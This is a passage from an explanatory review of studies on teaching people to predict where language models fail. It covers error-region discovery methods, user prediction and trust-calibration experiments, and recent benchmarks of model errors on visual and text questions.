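- **IntegrAI:** the algorithm clusters embeddings and GPT-4o describes each cluster. The researchers set it to look only for the model's errors and ignore people's habits.
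- **Mapper graphs:** this method divides the embeddings into small overlapping clusters and merges neighbours for as long as coverage multiplied by error ratio keeps rising.

The merging rule in the last method stops clusters from growing too broad. The error region in the example has a coverage of 0.75 and an error ratio of 3, so it scores 0.75 × 3, or 2.25. Adding ten neighbouring questions, one of them answered wrongly, would raise the coverage to 0.8 but lower the error ratio to 16/14. The score would fall to about 0.9, so the method would not merge them.

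Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched each known pattern, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). A method's score is its highest rating for each pattern, averaged across the patterns. When a person rated the descriptions from direct prompting, the ratings differed from o3-mini's by 0.05 points on average.

| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct prompting | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
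|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | – |
| GPT-3.5, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU health | 2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 1.7 |

Descriptions that score 4 usually contain enough detail to teach from, while those that score 3 often leave out something important. For abstract algebra, a description that mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups scored 4, but one from IntegrAI that mentioned only complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning scored 3.

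Direct prompting often scored close to 4, but IntegrAI never scored above 3.25, even when the researchers gave it the model's written reasoning. Stringham and colleagues conclude that poor descriptions may explain why the original lessons failed. Every method scored 3 or less on GPT-4o's single pattern, so having fewer patterns to find did not make the task easier.

The highest scores come from the easiest test, where GPT-3.5 did badly in all five mathematics subjects and a method could score well by naming the subjects in its input. Direct prompting is given no correctly answered questions, so it can describe what errors have in common but not whether the model does better elsewhere, and people who read failure reports have the same problem.

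The scores may also underrate IntegrAI, which normally uses records of people's reliance to choose its regions. Any method that found a real pattern spanning several school subjects would score poorly, because no label would match it. False patterns do not lower the scores, even though they could teach people to distrust correct answers.

### Can people learn to predict the failures?

In the last stage, Stringham and colleagues repeated the exam study with a different measure. Participants only decided whether to use GPT-3.5 for each question, without answering it. Their choices show whether they expected the model to succeed.

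The 20 participants chose "use AI", "do not use AI" or "uncertain" for each of 20 questions and explained their choices. They then studied IntegrAI's original descriptions of where GPT-3.5 did well and badly, practised with feedback, and judged the same questions again in a different order.

Eighteen of the 20 people improved. The gain was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0009), with an effect size of 0.88, which researchers usually consider large. It averaged 20 percentage points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 points for the others. Some people still scored badly after the lessons, as low as 25%.

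These results weaken the idea that poor descriptions caused the original failure. Most participants got better at the new test after learning from the same descriptions that had not helped people in the exam study.

However, part of the gain may come from how the researchers scored the test. Five of the 20 questions matched none of the taught descriptions, and the correct choice for those was "uncertain". Nobody could recognize such questions before seeing the descriptions, and the score on them rose from 0% before the lessons to 63% after. If the overall score counts all 20 questions equally, these five would add about 16 points, which is most or all of the average gain. The overall gain is therefore weak evidence that people became better at predicting GPT-3.5's errors. The results for individual subjects are more informative, but they include both gains and losses.

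The study also had no control group. People may have judged the questions differently the second time because they had already thought about them, or because they had learned what the researchers wanted. A group that read something unrelated between the two tests would show how much of the change came from the lessons. New questions in the second test would show whether people could apply the lessons to questions they hadn't seen before.

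The participants came from the researchers' network and were mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting on Prolific, but even after they rewrote the instructions, they trusted only two of six participants to have understood the task. People outside the field might gain more because they know less about language models, or gain less because they misunderstand the lessons.

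### Why better predictions may not raise team accuracy

As in the 100-question example, knowing where the AI often fails helps only people who can do better there themselves. If a pattern has an error ratio of *r*, the AI gets a share of

*1 / (1 + r)*

of its questions right, which is the figure a person has to beat.

| Error ratio | AI's accuracy | Effect of ignoring the AI for a person who is right 53% of the time |
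|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | Loses 14 points |
| 1 | 50% | Gains 3 points |
| 3 | 25% | Gains 28 points |

In the original exam study, people working alone got 53% of the questions right. If that figure held within each pattern, they would have benefited from ignoring GPT-3.5 only where its error ratio was above about 0.9. Stringham and colleagues' cutoff is 0.5, so for patterns between 0.5 and about 0.9, teaching people to follow the guideline could succeed by their measure but lower team accuracy.

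The loss depends on people having no other options. Outside an exam, someone who expects a chatbot to fail could look up the answer, ask an expert or put off the decision. The exam study's measure of team accuracy did not account for these options. Stringham and colleagues consider it an open problem how to guide people who know they should not use the model but cannot do the task themselves.

Predictions can also overstate how much the teaching helps, because choosing "do not use AI" in a test is easier than working without the AI. In the 2022 course by Mozannar and colleagues, people did not always follow even their own accurate lessons. Li, Liu and colleagues taught school students about false statements by language models and found that the students did not consistently take precautions afterwards (*I would have completely trusted the LLM's response*).

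Stringham and colleagues argue that the choice of measure alone can change whether teaching appears to work. That is possible, but their study cannot prove it because it did not measure team accuracy and differed from the original study in other ways. For instance, participants in the original study saw GPT-3.5's answers and explanations before deciding, and even those without lessons had a card listing GPT-3.5's accuracy by subject. Measuring both predictions and final answers for the same people would isolate the effect of the measure.

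### Where teaching made people worse

The lessons improved predictions for most subjects but made them worse for four.

| Subject | Correct before the lessons | Correct after the lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Sociology | 33% | 67% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

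The descriptions mention all but one of the subjects on which people improved, and none of the four on which they got worse. People seem to have applied the descriptions to subjects they didn't cover. One description said that GPT-3.5 did well on questions related to sociology, and people may have thought this included moral scenarios. Before the lessons, they expected GPT-3.5 to fail on 16 of the 25 moral questions they judged, and afterwards on only three.

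The opposite happened with statistics and machine learning, where people became less willing to use GPT-3.5 in cases where it would have succeeded. They had probably applied a warning about mathematics and quantitative calculations to these subjects. The same lessons could therefore increase over-reliance in one subject and under-reliance in another.

In the terms of the 2022 course, these people generalized with too large a radius. A more accurate list of failure patterns might not prevent this. Even if the description of sociology is correct, it could mislead someone who thinks sociology includes moral questions. Lessons could instead include examples just outside each pattern. The 2022 course did this, but people who took it also drew the boundaries in the wrong place.

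### Warning people without teaching a pattern

Developers could avoid the problem of boundaries by giving users a general warning about the system's limits. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 adults in the UK, using an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs.

Participants judged 15 of the AI's predictions. For each, they saw the photograph, a melanoma score, a score for how familiar this kind of image was to the AI, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. They rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. The tenth of participants who best estimated the AI's accuracy could earn a bonus. No participants learned the correct diagnoses.

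The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five introductions:

- no example predictions
- two examples in which the AI was confident
- two examples in which it was unconfident
- one example of each kind
- one example of each kind, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot even though the skin was the same

Despite the warning, people who saw the demonstration trusted individual predictions more than those who saw no examples, with average ratings of 73 and 67 out of 100. The difference was statistically significant and remained so after the researchers adjusted for factors such as people's general inclination to trust AI. A broader questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable difference after the same adjustment.

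Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance to see whether the warning made trust more accurate. For trust in individual predictions, the group with the demonstration differed significantly from the group with no examples on three of the six. The researchers describe the differences as inconsistent.

Only one of those two groups saw example predictions, so the warning was not the only difference between them. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples but no demonstration. Its average trust was about 71, which was 2 points lower, and the difference was not significant. The study therefore provides little evidence that the warning changed anything.

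Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, but the researchers could not fit a reliable model of calibration over time, so their evidence concerns changes in trust rather than in how well trust matched the AI's performance. People also had little chance to learn because they got no feedback. Without feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not reliably adjust to a bad adviser.

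Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. On average, the set explained 31% of the variation in the distance between people's trust and the AI's performance, and the introduction explained another 3%. But this distance depends partly on the AI's performance, which differed between sets. If everyone rated their trust at 70, and the AI was right on 11 of 15 cases in one set (73%) and 8 of 15 in another (53%), the distances would be 3 and 17 points. The set would then explain all of the variation, even though nobody had noticed a difference. For the trust ratings themselves, the percentages were much closer: the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

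The study measured trust rather than decisions, so it cannot show whether the warning would have changed how people relied on the AI. The warning also did not help people judge whether the AI was right in each of the 15 cases. Someone who knows that blurring can change a prediction still cannot tell which of several clear photographs the AI has misjudged. Lessons about failure patterns are meant to help people spot such errors, though people sometimes apply them to the wrong cases.

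### Do current models still have teachable patterns?

The models that Stringham and colleagues studied are out of date. The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity's last exam, the test that modern AI still struggles to pass* reports that language models now answer more than 90% of MMLU questions correctly. At 90%, the error ratio for the whole test is 0.11, so few subjects are likely to reach 0.5. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that models now master tests within months that researchers expected to stay difficult for years.

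Errors on images remain more concentrated. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. It included a question only if three people had answered it correctly. The models had three attempts at each question, and one right answer was enough to count it as solved.

Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, came from OpenAI. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). The error ratios below are calculated from the share of questions each model solved.

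| Skill | Sol solved | Astra solved | Sol's error ratio | Astra's error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following lines | 28.0% | 84.0% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Recognizing mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Reading text | 16.8% | 45.3% | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 8.3 | 2.6 |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, a lesson against using Sol to follow lines would have been out of date as soon as the user switched to Astra. If the user had kept applying it, most of the answers they rejected would have been right. An update can make a user's mental model obsolete in the same way. A lesson about counting would still have been useful after the switch.

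These figures exaggerate how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers removed questions that were easy for models. If they used Sol for this screening but not Astra, the table also exaggerates Astra's improvement over Sol. On the other hand, allowing three attempts makes the test easier than everyday use, where most users try only once. Judging from the percentages, only 25 questions tested line-following, compared with 131 for counting.

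Some of the remaining failures are easy to describe. In one picture, a speech bubble contained the misspelled word "cirto". Four leading models, including Astra, read it as "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, on all three attempts. A user could learn from this that models sometimes report the word they expect instead of the one written. Su and colleagues present such cases as illustrations and do not estimate how common they are.

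Single questions become outdated even faster than broad skills. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions in May and June 2026 and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong. By November, the best five of 18 models got 96–98% of the resulting test right on a single attempt. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers were due to errors in visual perception.

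This coverage is high, but it does not justify telling people to avoid the best models for images. If the same share holds for a model that is right 97% of the time, its error ratio on visual questions would reach 0.5 only if those questions made up less than about 7% of the test. For such a model, it would be better to advise people to check its answers about images than to advise them not to use it.

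The remaining errors are also less predictable. When the top five models had to answer whole families of similar questions correctly on every attempt, their average score fell to 86%. So a model may fail on one version of a question and succeed on another, or give different answers to the same one. Players of Marvin's game found errors harder to learn when the rule behind them was unreliable, and users of these models may too.

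Some weaknesses carry over from one model to another. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) grouped 1,253 text questions mainly by which of 18 models failed on them, then left out one model at a time and predicted which groups it would fail more than half the time. Predictions from the most similar remaining model had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. Many of the questions were ones that all the models failed, which makes prediction easier, and the test did not specifically compare old models with their successors.

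Developers could use such groups to decide what to test first in a new model. Teaching them to users would be harder, because 87% of the groups mixed questions from different tests, in some cases general knowledge questions with programming tasks. Saban found it more useful to organize failures by which models fail on a question than by the question's topic. But a person deciding whether to use a model usually knows only the question.
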